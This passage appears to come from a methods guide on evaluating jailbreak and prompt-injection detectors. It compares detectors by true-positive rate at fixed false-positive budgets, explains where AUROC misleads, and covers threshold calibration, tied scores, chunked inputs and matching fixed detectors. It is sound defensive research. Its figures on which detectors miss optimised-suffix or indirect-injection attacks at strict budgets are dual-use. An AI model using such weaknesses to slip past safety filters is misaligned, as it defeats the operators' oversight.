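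| Detector | AUROC | TPR at a 1% budget | TPR at a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

MTK has the highest AUROC and catches the most attacks when the false-positive rate (FPR) is limited to 5%, but at a 1% limit it catches fewer than half as many as the probe. A looser threshold doesn't explain the probe's lead at 1%, because its actual FPR was 0.4%, compared with 0.6% for MTK. At the 5% limit, the actual rates were 3.0% and 3.2%, a difference of one prompt in 500. MTK's 6-point lead at that limit is less certain, because a single benign prompt can move the threshold past a group of attacks with similar scores.

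With Mistral as the chat model, the order also reverses. The probe leads by 28.6% to 16.0% at an FPR limit of 1%, and MTK leads by 60.8% to 50.6% at a limit of 5%. But at the 5% limit, MTK's actual FPR was 4.8% and the probe's was only 2.8%, so some or all of MTK's lead may come from its higher FPR. The probe leads at both limits on Llama-2, and MTK leads at both on Vicuna.

Tehabsim and colleagues warn against reading their table as a ranking of detectors, because they had to port GradSafe to every chat model except Llama-2 and used an adapted version of HiddenDetect. Neither reason applies to MTK, which they ran from its published code, but MTK's results depend on a random seed that also selects the reference prompts. On Llama-3, the published seed gave the highest average AUROC of the 50 they tried, so MTK's AUROC in the table is probably higher than a typical seed would give.

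Earlier results on prompt injection show the same kind of reversal. Jacob and colleagues compared their own detector with existing ones at four FPRs. The results here cover three of the existing detectors and two versions of their own, built from different sizes of Google's FLAN-T5.

| Detector | AUROC | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
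| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 62.9% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 46.3% | 40.6% | 35.7% |

Prompt Guard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard but trails it at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.5%. It leads at 0.1% and trails again at 0.05%. The two ROC curves therefore cross at least three times, including once above 1%, where Prompt Guard must overtake InjecGuard to have the higher AUROC. The crossing between 0.1% and 0.05% may be chance, because results at the lowest rates rest on few benign prompts. The two FLAN-T5 versions differ by wider margins. The smaller model is clearly better at 1% and 0.5%, but the larger one is better at 0.1% and 0.05%. A developer who read only the 1% column would choose the wrong version for a service that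 needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower.

Some detectors have no usable threshold when the false-positive limit is strict. Protect AI's current detector caught 2.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and none at 0.1%. At 0.05%, the only threshold that met the limit was 1.0, which flags nothing. The same was true of a version of PromptShield built on DeBERTa, although it caught 31.5% of attacks at 0.1%. Presumably too many benign prompts share these detectors' highest scores. If the limit is below the lowest nonzero rate a detector can reach, the comparison shows only that the detector is unsuitable at that limit.

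Akinrele and Gowda trained a range of detectors on about 700 prompts, three times with different random divisions of the data, and tested them on datasets from other sources. The simplest, TF-IDF, weighs the words and word pairs in a prompt. On a test set with 339 injections and 339 hard benign prompts, it competed with a fine-tuned DeBERTa model as follows:

| Detector | Macro-F1 | TPR at 1% | TPR at 5% | TPR at 10% |
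|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.808 | 23.2% | 54.5% | 75.2% |
| DeBERTa | 0.731 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% |

On average, DeBERTa leads at the two stricter false-positive rates and TF-IDF leads at 10%. But DeBERTa's results varied widely between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points at 5% and 38 at 10%, so the reversal could easily disappear with three other runs.

On the in-distribution test set, RoBERTa (another small language model) combined with handwritten rules scores 96.0% to DeBERTa's 94.5% at a 5% false-positive rate. At a 1% rate, DeBERTa leads by 74.4% to 56.3%. The test set has only 40 benign prompts, so one false alarm is a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and a 1% limit allows none.

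The best detector also changes with the dataset. Protect AI's detector had the highest TPR at false-positive rates of 1% and 5% on Qualifire, a set of 3,986 prompts, half of them injections. With the hard benign prompts, it caught no attacks at the 1% rate and 0.3% of them at the 5% rate.

The choice of false-positive budget can decide the result, so the evaluator should fix the budget before seeing any scores. Otherwise, a team that had developed MTK could report results at a 5% false-positive rate and a team that had developed the probe could report them at 1%, and both reports would be accurate.

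### What AUROC hides and what it is good for

MTK's results on SAA attacks, which add an optimised suffix to a harmful request, show how a detector can have a high AUROC but a low TPR. On Llama-2, MTK has an AUROC of 0.942 for these attacks, but it catches only 11.4% of them at a realised FPR of 5.4%. At an FPR of 7.6%, it catches all of them. On 500 benign prompts, these two rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms, so 11 more false alarms raise the TPR from 11.4% to 100%.

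The likely explanation is that the attacks' scores lie close together. In the published SAA data, every prompt contains the same underlying request and differs mainly in its suffix. If all the attacks had exactly the same score and 5.8% of benign prompts scored higher, a random attack would outscore a random benign prompt 94.2% of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.942. But any threshold with an FPR below 5.8% would miss every attack, while a threshold just below the attacks' score would catch them all. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts instead followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would give a TPR of about 72% at an FPR of 5%.

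A detector can also have a low AUROC and still be useful at a strict budget. On Llama-2, the perplexity filter has an average AUROC of 0.574, barely better than guessing, but at the 1% budget it catches 17.1% of attacks, compared with 12.5% for MTK. Its realised FPR is also lower, at 0.6% against 1.4%. The filter is of little use against most fluent attacks, but it catches every SAA attack, probably because the suffixes are such improbable text. SAA is one of the twelve attack families in the average, so it alone contributes 8.3 of the 17.1 points.

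More generally, AUROC depends little on performance at low FPRs, because FPRs below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC graph's area. Two detectors can therefore differ by only 0.01 in AUROC even if, at an FPR of 1%, one catches every attack and the other catches none.

Reporting TPR at a low FPR came to this field from privacy research. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues objected to evaluating these attacks by AUROC because it includes FPRs too high to matter, and called for TPR at low FPRs instead. Tehabsim and colleagues cite this argument for jailbreak detectors, and *Passing the Test You Trained On* cites membership inference as a precedent for reporting TPR at 1% FPR. In 2025, Jacob and colleagues believed they were the first to choose thresholds for prompt-injection detectors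 by a target FPR.

AUROC is still useful for explaining why a detector fails. On Llama-3, MTK and the linear probe both catch almost no SAA attacks at a 5% FPR. MTK has an AUROC of 0.918 on these attacks, so it ranks them above most benign prompts and would catch them at a somewhat higher FPR. The probe has an AUROC of 0.586, so it barely separates them from benign prompts and no threshold will help much. HiddenDetect has an AUROC of 0.090, so it scores them lower than nearly all benign prompts.

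AUROC also allows a rough comparison of detectors whose thresholds were set in different ways. *PIDS-Bench* tuned its own detectors' thresholds on validation data but ran outside detectors at 0.5, and it treats AUROC as the more stable basis for comparing the two groups. Because AUROC uses every benign prompt, it's steadier on a small dataset than a TPR measured at a threshold that depends on the two or three highest-scoring ones. A developer can use AUROC to discard weak designs before collecting enough benign prompts to measure a low FPR.

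The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), sometimes recommended as a better summary when attacks are rare, depends on the share of attacks in the test data, as precision does. A detector that scores at random has an AUPRC equal to that share. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), 88.2% of the pooled test prompts are attacks, so random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 0.88. A prompted judge has the highest AUROC and AUPRC in that comparison, but at an FPR of 1% no method catches more than 12.5% of attacks, and the weakest catches 0.9%. The paper concludes that, on this mixture of data, none of the methods is fit to block inputs on its own at a low FPR.

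### Partial AUROC and several budgets

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR. Dividing the area by that FPR gives the average TPR over all FPRs from zero to the chosen one. In the invented example from the start, the detector had a TPR of 60% at an FPR of 1% and 80% at 5%. If straight lines connect the origin and these two points, the area up to 5% is 0.031 and the average TPR is 0.031 / 0.05, or 62%.

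Software packages scale this area differently. A common alternative stretches it so that random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1:

½ × (1 + (A − b²/2) / (b − b²/2))

Here A is the area and b is the highest FPR. The same curve now gets 0.81. Without the formula, a reader who sees 0.031, 0.62 or 0.81 can't tell whether the detector is good, and figures from two papers that use different scalings can't be meaningfully compared.

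Readers should treat the partial AUROCs in *PIDS-Bench* with caution, because one of them conflicts with another reported result. Below an FPR of 10%, the paper gives its DeBERTa detector a partial AUROC of 0.850 and its DistilBERT detector 0.937, which reverses their order by full AUROC. But it also reports that the DeBERTa detector catches 98.4% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. The TPR cannot fall as the FPR rises, so the detector's average TPR over FPRs from 0 to 10% must be at least 0.9 × 98.4%, or 88.6%. Its partial AUROC should therefore be at least 0.886, or 0.94 with the stretched formula, and 0.850 is below both. The DeBERTa detector also has the higher TPR at an FPR of 1%, 98.4% against 96.3% for DistilBERT.

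Even a correct partial AUROC is an average, so it can hide a point within its range where two detectors' ROC curves cross. The TPR at several fixed FPRs is easier to check and lets readers who need different FPRs find the relevant result. An evaluator might choose one FPR for the main result and add others several times lower and higher, such as 0.1% and 5% around a main rate of 1%. Reporting the TPR at 1% is useful even if the application needs another rate, because so many published results use it. An ROC curve with a logarithmic FPR axis shows the remaining rates, since a linear axis squeezes everything below 1% against the left edge.

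### Matching on something other than the false-positive rate

An evaluator can also match the detectors' TPRs and compare their FPRs. In the results of Jacob and colleagues, the first Prompt Guard and Fmops each catch 13% of attacks at an FPR of about 1%. InjecGuard catches 16.3% at an FPR of 0.5%, so it can reach 13% with less than half the false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* similarly requires an F1 of at least 0.95 and finds each detector's lowest FPR on hard benign prompts under that condition.

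Comparing detectors at equal TPR suits an organisation with a fixed security requirement, such as catching 95% of a known set of attacks before an agent may handle payments. It shows how much inconvenience each detector causes at that level of protection. But the result depends on the attacks in the test set, which are usually harder to make representative than the benign inputs. An operator can use current logs to estimate future harmless traffic, whereas attackers change their methods in response to the detector. A detector that catches 95% of old attacks may catch only 40% of new ones and would still raise false alarms.

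For agents, comparing detectors at equal loss of utility can be more meaningful than comparing them at equal FPR. The evaluator has the agent carry out a set of attack-free tasks, first without a detector and then with each one, and adjusts the thresholds until every detector reduces the share of completed tasks by the same amount, say from 80% to 77%. The evaluator then compares the shares of attacks that the detectors prevent. This method weights false alarms by their effect on the task. Flagging a weather report that the agent didn't need doesn't affect the task, while flagging the only email that contains the flight number makes it fail. Two detectors with equal FPRs on tool outputs could therefore reduce utility by considerably different amounts, for instance if one tends to flag long documents and the tasks depend on those.

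The disadvantage is that the result depends on the agent and the tasks as well as the detector. A more capable agent might recover from a blocked tool output by trying another source, and so lose fewer tasks with the same detector. The runs are also expensive, and an agent doesn't complete exactly the same tasks each time, so a loss of three tasks in a hundred may be partly due to chance. The method is worthwhile for choosing a detector for one particular agent, but FPR is easier to reproduce in a general comparison of detectors on public datasets.

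Companies with live traffic have a further option, which is to set each detector's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of it. This requires no labels on the traffic, and it suits services where each flagged input has the same cost, such as a call to a second model. The attacks for measuring TPR have to come from elsewhere. The share of traffic that a detector flags is

flagged share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

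Matching the flagged share is almost the same as matching FPR as long as attacks are much rarer than flags. With one attack in 1,000 inputs and a flagged share of 1%, a detector that catches 95% of attacks has an FPR of 0.91%, and one that catches 20% has an FPR of 0.98%. With a flagged share of 0.1%, the first detector's FPR is 0.005% and the second's is 0.08%, sixteen times as high. The better detector spends nearly all of its flags on real attacks, so matching flagged shares gives it a much stricter threshold. Evaluators should therefore keep the flagged share several times higher than any plausible attack share, or label a sample of the flagged inputs to estimate how many were attacks.

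## Setting the thresholds when every detector gives a score

After choosing a false-positive budget, the evaluator sets a threshold for each detector to meet it. If a detector returns a score, the evaluator can find this threshold using only benign prompts. However, the detector's actual false-positive rate can end up well away from the budget depending on how the evaluator handles tied scores, long inputs and mixed datasets.

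### The procedure

The evaluator first runs every detector on the same inputs and stores the scores. They then split the benign prompts into a calibration set, for setting the thresholds, and a test set. All the attacks go into the test set because the thresholds don't depend on them.

The two benign sets must not share prompts, or the test would partly repeat the calibration. Different public datasets can share prompts. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in the 18-dataset collection were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. Near-duplicates, such as one email template with different names, cause the same problem. Goehausen and Sousa group two prompts if they share at least about 80% of their distinct five-character sequences, and in one check they keep each group on one side of the split. Their method misses close paraphrases and translations.

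The evaluator then sets each detector's threshold at a quantile of that detector's own calibration scores. With a budget α, Tehabsim and colleagues write this as

threshold = Q₁₋α (scores of the benign calibration prompts)

and flag an input only if its score is strictly above the threshold. For a budget of 1%, the threshold is the 0.99 quantile, the score that 1% of the calibration prompts exceed.

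The evaluator then keeps the thresholds fixed. For example, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sets thresholds for Protect AI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 at the 0.99 quantile of scores on ordinary benign prompts and applies them unchanged to every other dataset. Finally, the evaluator reports the realised FPR and the TPR on the test set.

Suppose an evaluator has 3,000 benign prompts and 500 attacks, and uses 1,000 of the benign prompts for calibration. A 1% false-positive limit allows ten false alarms among those 1,000, so each detector's threshold is its eleventh-highest calibration score.

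| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at a threshold of 0.5 | 84% | 61% |
| FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Tenth-highest calibration score | 0.952 | 0.318 |
| Eleventh-highest score (new threshold) | 0.941 | 0.307 |
| Benign test prompts flagged | 23 of 2,000 | 18 of 2,000 |
| Realised FPR | 1.15% | 0.90% |
| Attacks flagged | 290 of 500 | 345 of 500 |
| TPR | 58% | 69% |

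Detector A catches far more attacks than B when both use a threshold of 0.5, but B's TPR is 11 points higher when each threshold is set for a 1% FPR budget. The realised FPRs at that budget aren't exactly equal, because each threshold depends on a few high-scoring calibration prompts. B still ranks clearly ahead on this test set, since it has both the higher TPR and the lower FPR.

The procedure slightly overshoots the budget on average. A new benign prompt's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 positions around the 1,000 ranked calibration scores, and 11 of those positions are above the eleventh-highest score, so the expected FPR is 11/1,001, or 1.1%. Using the tenth-highest score instead lowers the expected FPR to just below 1.0%.

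The overshoot matters more with small calibration sets. *PVDetector* (2026) presents a detector for agents with a narrowly defined purpose. It calibrates that detector's threshold, and those of the adjustable detectors it compares against, to an FPR of at most 1% on 100 benign queries, which allows one false alarm. With the threshold at the second-highest score, the expected FPR on new queries would be 2/101, about twice the 1% limit.

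### Ties, saturated scores and unreachable budgets

Suppose that detector B had given the same score, 0.307, to all the calibration prompts ranked 8th to 30th. The eleventh-highest score would still be 0.307. Only 7 of the 1,000 prompts would score above it, so flagging those would give an FPR of 0.7%. Flagging the 23 tied prompts as well would bring the total to 30 and the FPR to 3%. The strict inequality therefore keeps the detector within its budget on the calibration set. Some detectors, including Goehausen and Sousa's, flag scores at or above the threshold, so the evaluator has to set their thresholds just above the tied score.

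Detector B would now have a false-positive rate of 0.7%, and A would have 1%. The evaluator can make the rates equal again by raising A's threshold to its eighth-highest calibration score, which leaves seven scores above it. Alternatively, the evaluator can flag 3 of B's 23 tied prompts at random, which brings B to exactly 1%. This is equivalent to drawing a straight line between two neighbouring operating points on the ROC curve. No single threshold gives that result, so the evaluator should say that the figure is interpolated.

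Processing the scores can also create ties. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) studied image filters in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. These filters ask a vision-language model whether an image is safe and use the probability of the answer "unsafe" as the score. They adjusted some scores with isotonic regression, which can map a range of different scores to one value. With a 5% FPR budget, the resulting ties left one model's filter with an FPR of 2.5% on the training images, compared with 5.0% without the adjustment.

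An adjustment that keeps all scores distinct and in the same order has no such effect. Weng and colleagues applied one, moved the thresholds along with the scores, and found that none of 127,428 decisions changed. Detectors therefore don't need well-calibrated probabilities to be compared at equal FPRs.

Rounding can also create ties, because many detectors give scores extremely close to 0 or 1. Jacob and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.99988 for the first Prompt Guard. An evaluator who had saved its scores to three decimal places couldn't have set that threshold, because every score from 0.9995 upwards would have become 1.000. Half precision, a 16-bit number format common for running language models, has the same problem, because its largest value below 1 is about 0.9995.

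The remedy is to store logits, which stretch out both ends of the scale:

logit = ln (p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of "attack". On this scale, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.999 becomes 6.9 and 0.99988 becomes 9.0. In a two-label classifier, the logit equals the difference between the network's two raw outputs, so the evaluator can compute it before the probability is rounded to 1. Computing it from a stored probability of 1.000 doesn't recover the lost digits. Logits might also have separated the benign prompts that left Protect AI's detector without a usable threshold at a budget of 0.05%.

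Some budgets can't be met exactly because the number of false alarms must be a whole number. NotInject has 339 prompts, so a 1% budget allows 3.39 false alarms. The evaluator has to round down to 3, an FPR of 0.88%, and should report that figure instead of 1%.

### What counts as one input

A false-positive rate also needs a unit. *Confidently Wrong* cuts long inputs off at Prompt Guard 2's limit of 512 tokens, whereas Fomin used the same model to score them in chunks. With truncation, the detector can't catch an injection on the third page of a document, while chunking gives it several chances to raise a false alarm on a harmless document. A threshold calibrated for one set-up therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

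If the evaluator calibrates on individual chunks, a 1% FPR per chunk becomes about 9.6% for a document of ten independent chunks. If a false alarm blocks the whole document, the evaluator should instead calibrate on documents, by taking the highest chunk score in each benign document and setting the threshold at the 0.99 quantile of those maxima. With 1,000 benign documents of ten chunks each, ten documents exceed this threshold. If the threshold were the 0.99 quantile of all 10,000 chunk scores, 100 chunks would exceed it, and they could come from as many as 100 documents.

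The formula given earlier for false alarms over several windows can also be turned around to find the FPR per chunk that would give a chosen FPR α per document of N chunks:

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For α = 1% and ten chunks, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% per chunk. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* splits 2,000-word documents into 402 windows, which lowers the rate to 0.0025% per window, or one false alarm in 40,000 windows. Few calibration sets are large enough to measure a rate that low. The formula also assumes that chunks are independent. Overlapping windows share most of their text, so their false alarms tend to occur together and the formula sets the threshold too high. Ranking the calibration documents by their maximum scores doesn't require independence, but the documents should be about as long as those the detector will receive.

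Chunk size also shifts the operating point. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long texts, most detectors missed more attacks as the chunks grew longer, while their FPRs fell. An evaluator who changes the chunk size after calibration therefore has to recalibrate.

The unit that a false-positive rate (FPR) describes can change between testing and use, as it does with Goehausen and Sousa's figures for Gate. Every prompt in their test collection fits into a single chunk, so their FPR of 1% is a rate per short prompt. In production, Gate splits long inputs into chunks and keeps the highest score. If each chunk of a benign document had the same chance of being flagged as a benign benchmark prompt, independently of the other chunks, a ten-chunk document would have a false-alarm rate of 9.6% at the published threshold.

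### One threshold for all datasets, or one for each

When the test data come from several datasets, the evaluator can set one global threshold for each detector or a separate threshold for each dataset. Goehausen and Sousa use a global one. They search a grid of candidates and choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those whose pooled FPR, calculated over the benign prompts of all 16 datasets together, is at most 1%.

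On their data, this rule gives nearly the same threshold as the quantile procedure. About 73% of the prompts are attacks, so loosening the threshold usually raises F1 and the rule selects a threshold close to the 1% FPR limit. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, PromptShield would have an F1 of about 0.16 at an FPR of 1% and 0.49 at 0.1%, so the rule would not select the 1% threshold even though the limit allows it. Two detectors under the same limit could then end up at different FPRs. Weng and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the threshold with the highest TPR within the limit.

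A pooled FPR of 1% can also hide large differences between datasets. At Gate's global threshold, the FPR is 2.7% on NotInject and 1.4% on the benign part of WildGuard. These two sets account for about 23 of the roughly 32 false alarms, and the FPR on the other benign prompts is about 0.5%. A collection with more hard benign prompts would have required a stricter threshold. Two detectors can have the same pooled FPR even if one raises most of its false alarms on suspicious vocabulary and the other on ordinary email.

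To check whether one threshold suits all the datasets, Goehausen and Sousa find the threshold that would meet the target FPR on each dataset alone, subtract the global threshold from it, and take the standard deviation of these differences. A small standard deviation is meant to show that the global threshold transfers well, but the same change in threshold can change the FPR by different amounts. For the first Prompt Guard, moving the threshold by less than 0.001 near the top of the scale lowered the FPR by 0.8 percentage points. The actual FPR on each benign dataset at the global threshold is easier to interpret.

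Setting a separate threshold for each dataset can change the results considerably. On Goehausen and Sousa's 125 prompts from BIPIA, Gate has an F1 of 80.2% at the global threshold and 91.9% at a looser one. Neither threshold raises false alarms on that dataset, so these scores correspond to TPRs of about 67% and 85%. On ILION-Bench, a dataset with an unusual role-playing format, a separate threshold raises F1 from 74.6% to 83.6%, but the FPR at that threshold is 7.9%.

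Per-dataset thresholds measure how well a detector separates attacks from benign prompts within each source, once it is tuned to that source. They match the needs of a developer who runs separate filters for emails and chat messages and has benign examples of both. A global threshold better matches those of a company that screens mixed traffic from many customers and doesn't know which source an input resembles. For a general comparison, the TPR at a global threshold is the better main result, with the FPR for each benign dataset beside it. Per-dataset thresholds help explain a poor result. If the TPR on a dataset recovers with its own threshold, the detector separates those attacks from benign prompts well, and only the global threshold was wrong for them.

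### Why choosing the threshold on the test data flatters the result

If an evaluator with few benign prompts skips the split and sets the thresholds on the test set, the measured FPR is 1% by construction, so it doesn't show whether the detectors would stay within the budget on other prompts. The TPR also tends to be slightly too high, because of the overshoot described above.

This second effect is small if the test set is large and the evaluator chooses only the threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets its 1% thresholds on the same benign prompts it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. On its 1,200 benign prompts from BIPIA, a threshold with 12 scores above it would have an expected FPR of 1.08% on new prompts of the same kind. The advantage differs slightly between detectors, because an extra 0.08 percentage points of FPR lets a detector catch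 more additional attacks if its ROC curve is steep at that point.

The bias grows with the number of options the evaluator tries. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows that choosing between models by their measured performance can overfit the data, just as training can. Any measurement on a finite sample is partly luck, and the option with the best measurement has usually been lucky. Suppose 15 wordings of a judge's instruction are equally good, and each measured TPR has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 15 would appear, on average, about 3.5 points better than it is. The same bias arises when an evaluator tries several chunk sizes, layers or budgets and reports the combination that did best on the test data.

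Goehausen and Sousa describe choosing their main threshold in two ways. In one passage they select it on the same predictions they use to report results, and in another on separate validation data. Each prediction comes from a version of Gate that hadn't trained on that prompt, but this doesn't make the threshold independent of the prompts. With about 3,260 benign prompts and a coarse grid, the effect on the TPR is probably small. But if the first description is correct, the reported FPR of 1.0% only confirms that the selection rule worked.

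Choosing a threshold on the test data is legitimate when the aim is to show that a detector fails. *PIDS-Bench* searched for the best possible threshold on its own hard benign prompts, using their labels. Even so, the lowest FPR at which its fine-tuned DeBERTa model caught at least half the attacks was 15.5%. A threshold chosen without these labels couldn't do better on the same prompts, so the problem is how the detector ranks them.

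### Thresholds fixed in advance and thresholds matched afterwards

Even with a proper split, the detectors' FPRs on the test data are rarely equal, and they can differ widely when that data comes from another source. The evaluator can then use the stored scores to adjust the thresholds until the FPRs on the test data match. This shows which detector better separates these attacks from these benign inputs at a given FPR, but nobody could have set those thresholds before seeing the test data. Results at the original thresholds show the performance an operator would have got, including whether each detector stayed within its allowed FPR.

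Weng and colleagues report both. They tested seven vision-language models with 15 wordings of the safety question and compared two ways of scoring an image. One averages the scores from all 15 wordings, and the other uses the single wording that caught the most unsafe images within the budget on the training data. They set the thresholds for a 5% FPR on UnsafeBench's training images, then tested those thresholds on other UnsafeBench images and on HoliSafe-Bench, a dataset of images paired with text. The table gives averages over the seven models.

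| Test data | Score | FPR, fixed in advance | TPR, fixed in advance | TPR, matched afterwards at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench | Average of 15 wordings | 6.0% | 29.7% | 26.8% |
| UnsafeBench | Best single wording | 5.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% |
| HoliSafe-Bench | Average of 15 wordings | 17.4% | 40.7% | 21.2% |
| HoliSafe-Bench | Best single wording | 16.2% | 35.6% | 19.8% |

On UnsafeBench, the realised FPRs are nearly equal, and the single wording leads by about one point under both methods. On HoliSafe-Bench, the fixed thresholds produce more than three times as many false alarms as intended. With those thresholds, the average of 15 wordings catches 5.1 points more unsafe inputs than the single wording, but at a higher FPR. When both FPRs are set to 5%, its lead falls to 1.3 points.

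The averages hide much larger differences for individual models. On HoliSafe-Bench, these two models change their order:

| Model | Score | Fixed: FPR | Fixed: TPR | Matched at 5%: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Average of 15 wordings | 25.0% | 54.4% | 19.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Best single wording | 1.4% | 7.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Average of 15 wordings | 2.6% | 26.3% | 32.2% |
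| Qwen3-VL-4B | Best single wording | 9.9% | 42.2% | 30.6% |

With MiniCPM-V, the fixed TPRs make the average look seven times as good as the single wording, although the two are almost equal at the same FPR. But the average also flagged a quarter of the safe inputs with a threshold meant to flag 5%. The matched TPRs don't show this, so an operator needs the results at the fixed threshold as well.

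Weng and colleagues interpolate between neighbouring points on the ROC curve to reach an FPR of exactly 5%, so some of the matched figures mix two thresholds. Their accompanying results also include the highest TPR that a single threshold can reach at an FPR of no more than 5%. Readers can infer little about other rates from a match at 5%. On HoliSafe-Bench, the single wording leads by 0.9 points at an FPR of 1%, while the average leads by 2.4 points at 10%.

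To support a claim about how a detector behaves in use, an evaluator needs to fix the threshold in advance and report the realised FPR. To show that one detector is better than another at a 1% FPR, the evaluator can match the thresholds afterwards, provided that they say so. Fomin's comparison of the activation probe with Prompt Guard 2 uses thresholds matched afterwards. The roughly 41,000 benign prompts make the matched FPR of 0.4% precise for that collection, but a developer who copied the probe's threshold could still get a very different FPR on a company's own email.

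## When one detector's threshold cannot be moved

An evaluator can't choose the FPR of a fixed detector, such as a service that returns only yes or no. To compare it with a scoring detector, the evaluator can move the scoring detector's threshold until both have the same FPR.

### Matching from one side

The evaluator runs the fixed detector on the benign prompts and counts its false alarms. They then adjust the scoring detector's threshold until it raises the same number on the same prompts, and compare the two TPRs. The numbers below are invented.

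| | Benign prompts flagged | FPR | Attacks flagged | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no service | 64 of 2,000 | 3.2% | 365 of 500 | 73% |
| Scoring detector, threshold 0.5 | 18 of 2,000 | 0.9% | 340 of 500 | 68% |
| Scoring detector, threshold 0.21 | 64 of 2,000 | 3.2% | 395 of 500 | 79% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the scoring detector catches fewer attacks than the service. At the service's own FPR, it catches 6 points more.

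The comparison has to use the fixed detector's false-positive rate, so this result doesn't show which detector would be better at 1%. An operator who allows at most 1% false positives doesn't need to know, because the fixed detector exceeds that limit and the scoring detector can meet it.

An evaluator with several fixed detectors has to match each one's FPR separately, as Fomin did with Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard and the judge. These matches don't rank the fixed detectors against each other. A scoring detector might beat one fixed detector by 10 points at an FPR of 1% and another by 5 points at 4%, and the first fixed detector could still be better than the second.

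A fixed detector's FPR also changes with the inputs. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) tested seven security tools against a baseline, ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo instructed to answer "true" for malicious prompts and "false" for benign ones. They used the deepset dataset and their own benchmark of 500 prompts, 121 of them benign. They ran the benchmark twice, first with the user's prompt alone and then with the application's system prompt in front of it. Lakera Guard's FPR was 5.7% in the first run, 14.0% in the second and 0.7% on deepset. ChatGPT's rates, in the same order, were 43.8%, 85.9% and 43.1%.

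The evaluator therefore has to measure the fixed detector's FPR on the same benign inputs, in the same format, that are used to set the other detector's threshold. Fomin's judge with its standard instruction had an FPR of 4.4% on the large benign collection and 1.4% on a smaller set. Setting another detector's threshold for a 4.4% FPR on the smaller set would have allowed it about three times as many false alarms as the judge.

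### When matching is unnecessary or impossible

Two detectors can be compared without matching their false-positive rates if one has both the lower FPR and the higher TPR on the same data. Palit and Woods's results on the deepset dataset (399 benign prompts and 263 attacks) include several such pairs.

| Tool | FPR | TPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | 0.0% | 38.9% | 0.560 |
| Lakera Guard | 0.7% | 70.7% | 0.823 |
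| LLM Guard | 1.0% | 41.4% | 0.579 |
| Vigil | 1.2% | 45.2% | 0.615 |
| Rebuff | 28.8% | 75.6% | 0.689 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 as judge | 43.1% | 95.0% | 0.729 |

Lakera Guard has a higher TPR and a lower FPR than both LLM Guard and Vigil. Rebuff has a higher TPR than Lakera Guard, but Lakera Guard still does better under the random-flagging method used earlier to compare Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detector. If Lakera Guard also flagged a random 16.7% of the inputs it lets through, it would match Rebuff's TPR with an FPR of about 17%, well below Rebuff's 28.8%.

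The same method fails for the ChatGPT judge. Lakera Guard would need an FPR of about 83% to reach a TPR of 95.0% by random flagging, which is higher than the judge's 43.1%. These figures don't show which of the two separates attacks from benign prompts better, and neither tool's published results include another operating point. Few operators could tolerate the judge's FPR, so the answer wouldn't matter to most of them.

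If the operator accepts no false alarms on these prompts, only Azure qualifies. At a false-positive rate of 0.7%, or three false alarms, Lakera Guard is better. Because Azure's threshold is fixed, the operator could reach that rate with Azure only by flagging a few more inputs at random. This would raise Azure's TPR to 39.3%, far below Lakera Guard's 70.7%.

Matching is also impossible if a competitor's FPR is unpublished and can't be calculated from other figures, or if the scoring detector has so many tied scores that no threshold brings its FPR close to the fixed detector's.

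### Four wordings of one judge

Fomin's four wordings of the judge's instruction give four operating points. The test used 10,054 prompts from three indirect-injection datasets and three benign ones. The last row shows the activation probe's result on the same prompts.

| Instruction to the judge | FPR | TPR on indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording, no examples | 1.4% | 11.0% |
| Mentions indirect injection by name | 0.5% | 23.5% |
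| Includes three worked examples | 3.5% | 46.0% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 18.9% | 93.0% |
| Activation probe, threshold 0.5 | 3.4% | 68.2% |

This judge does better on both rates when the wording names indirect injection than it does with the standard wording, so a paper that tested only the standard wording would underrate it. Fomin's main results table uses only the standard wording.

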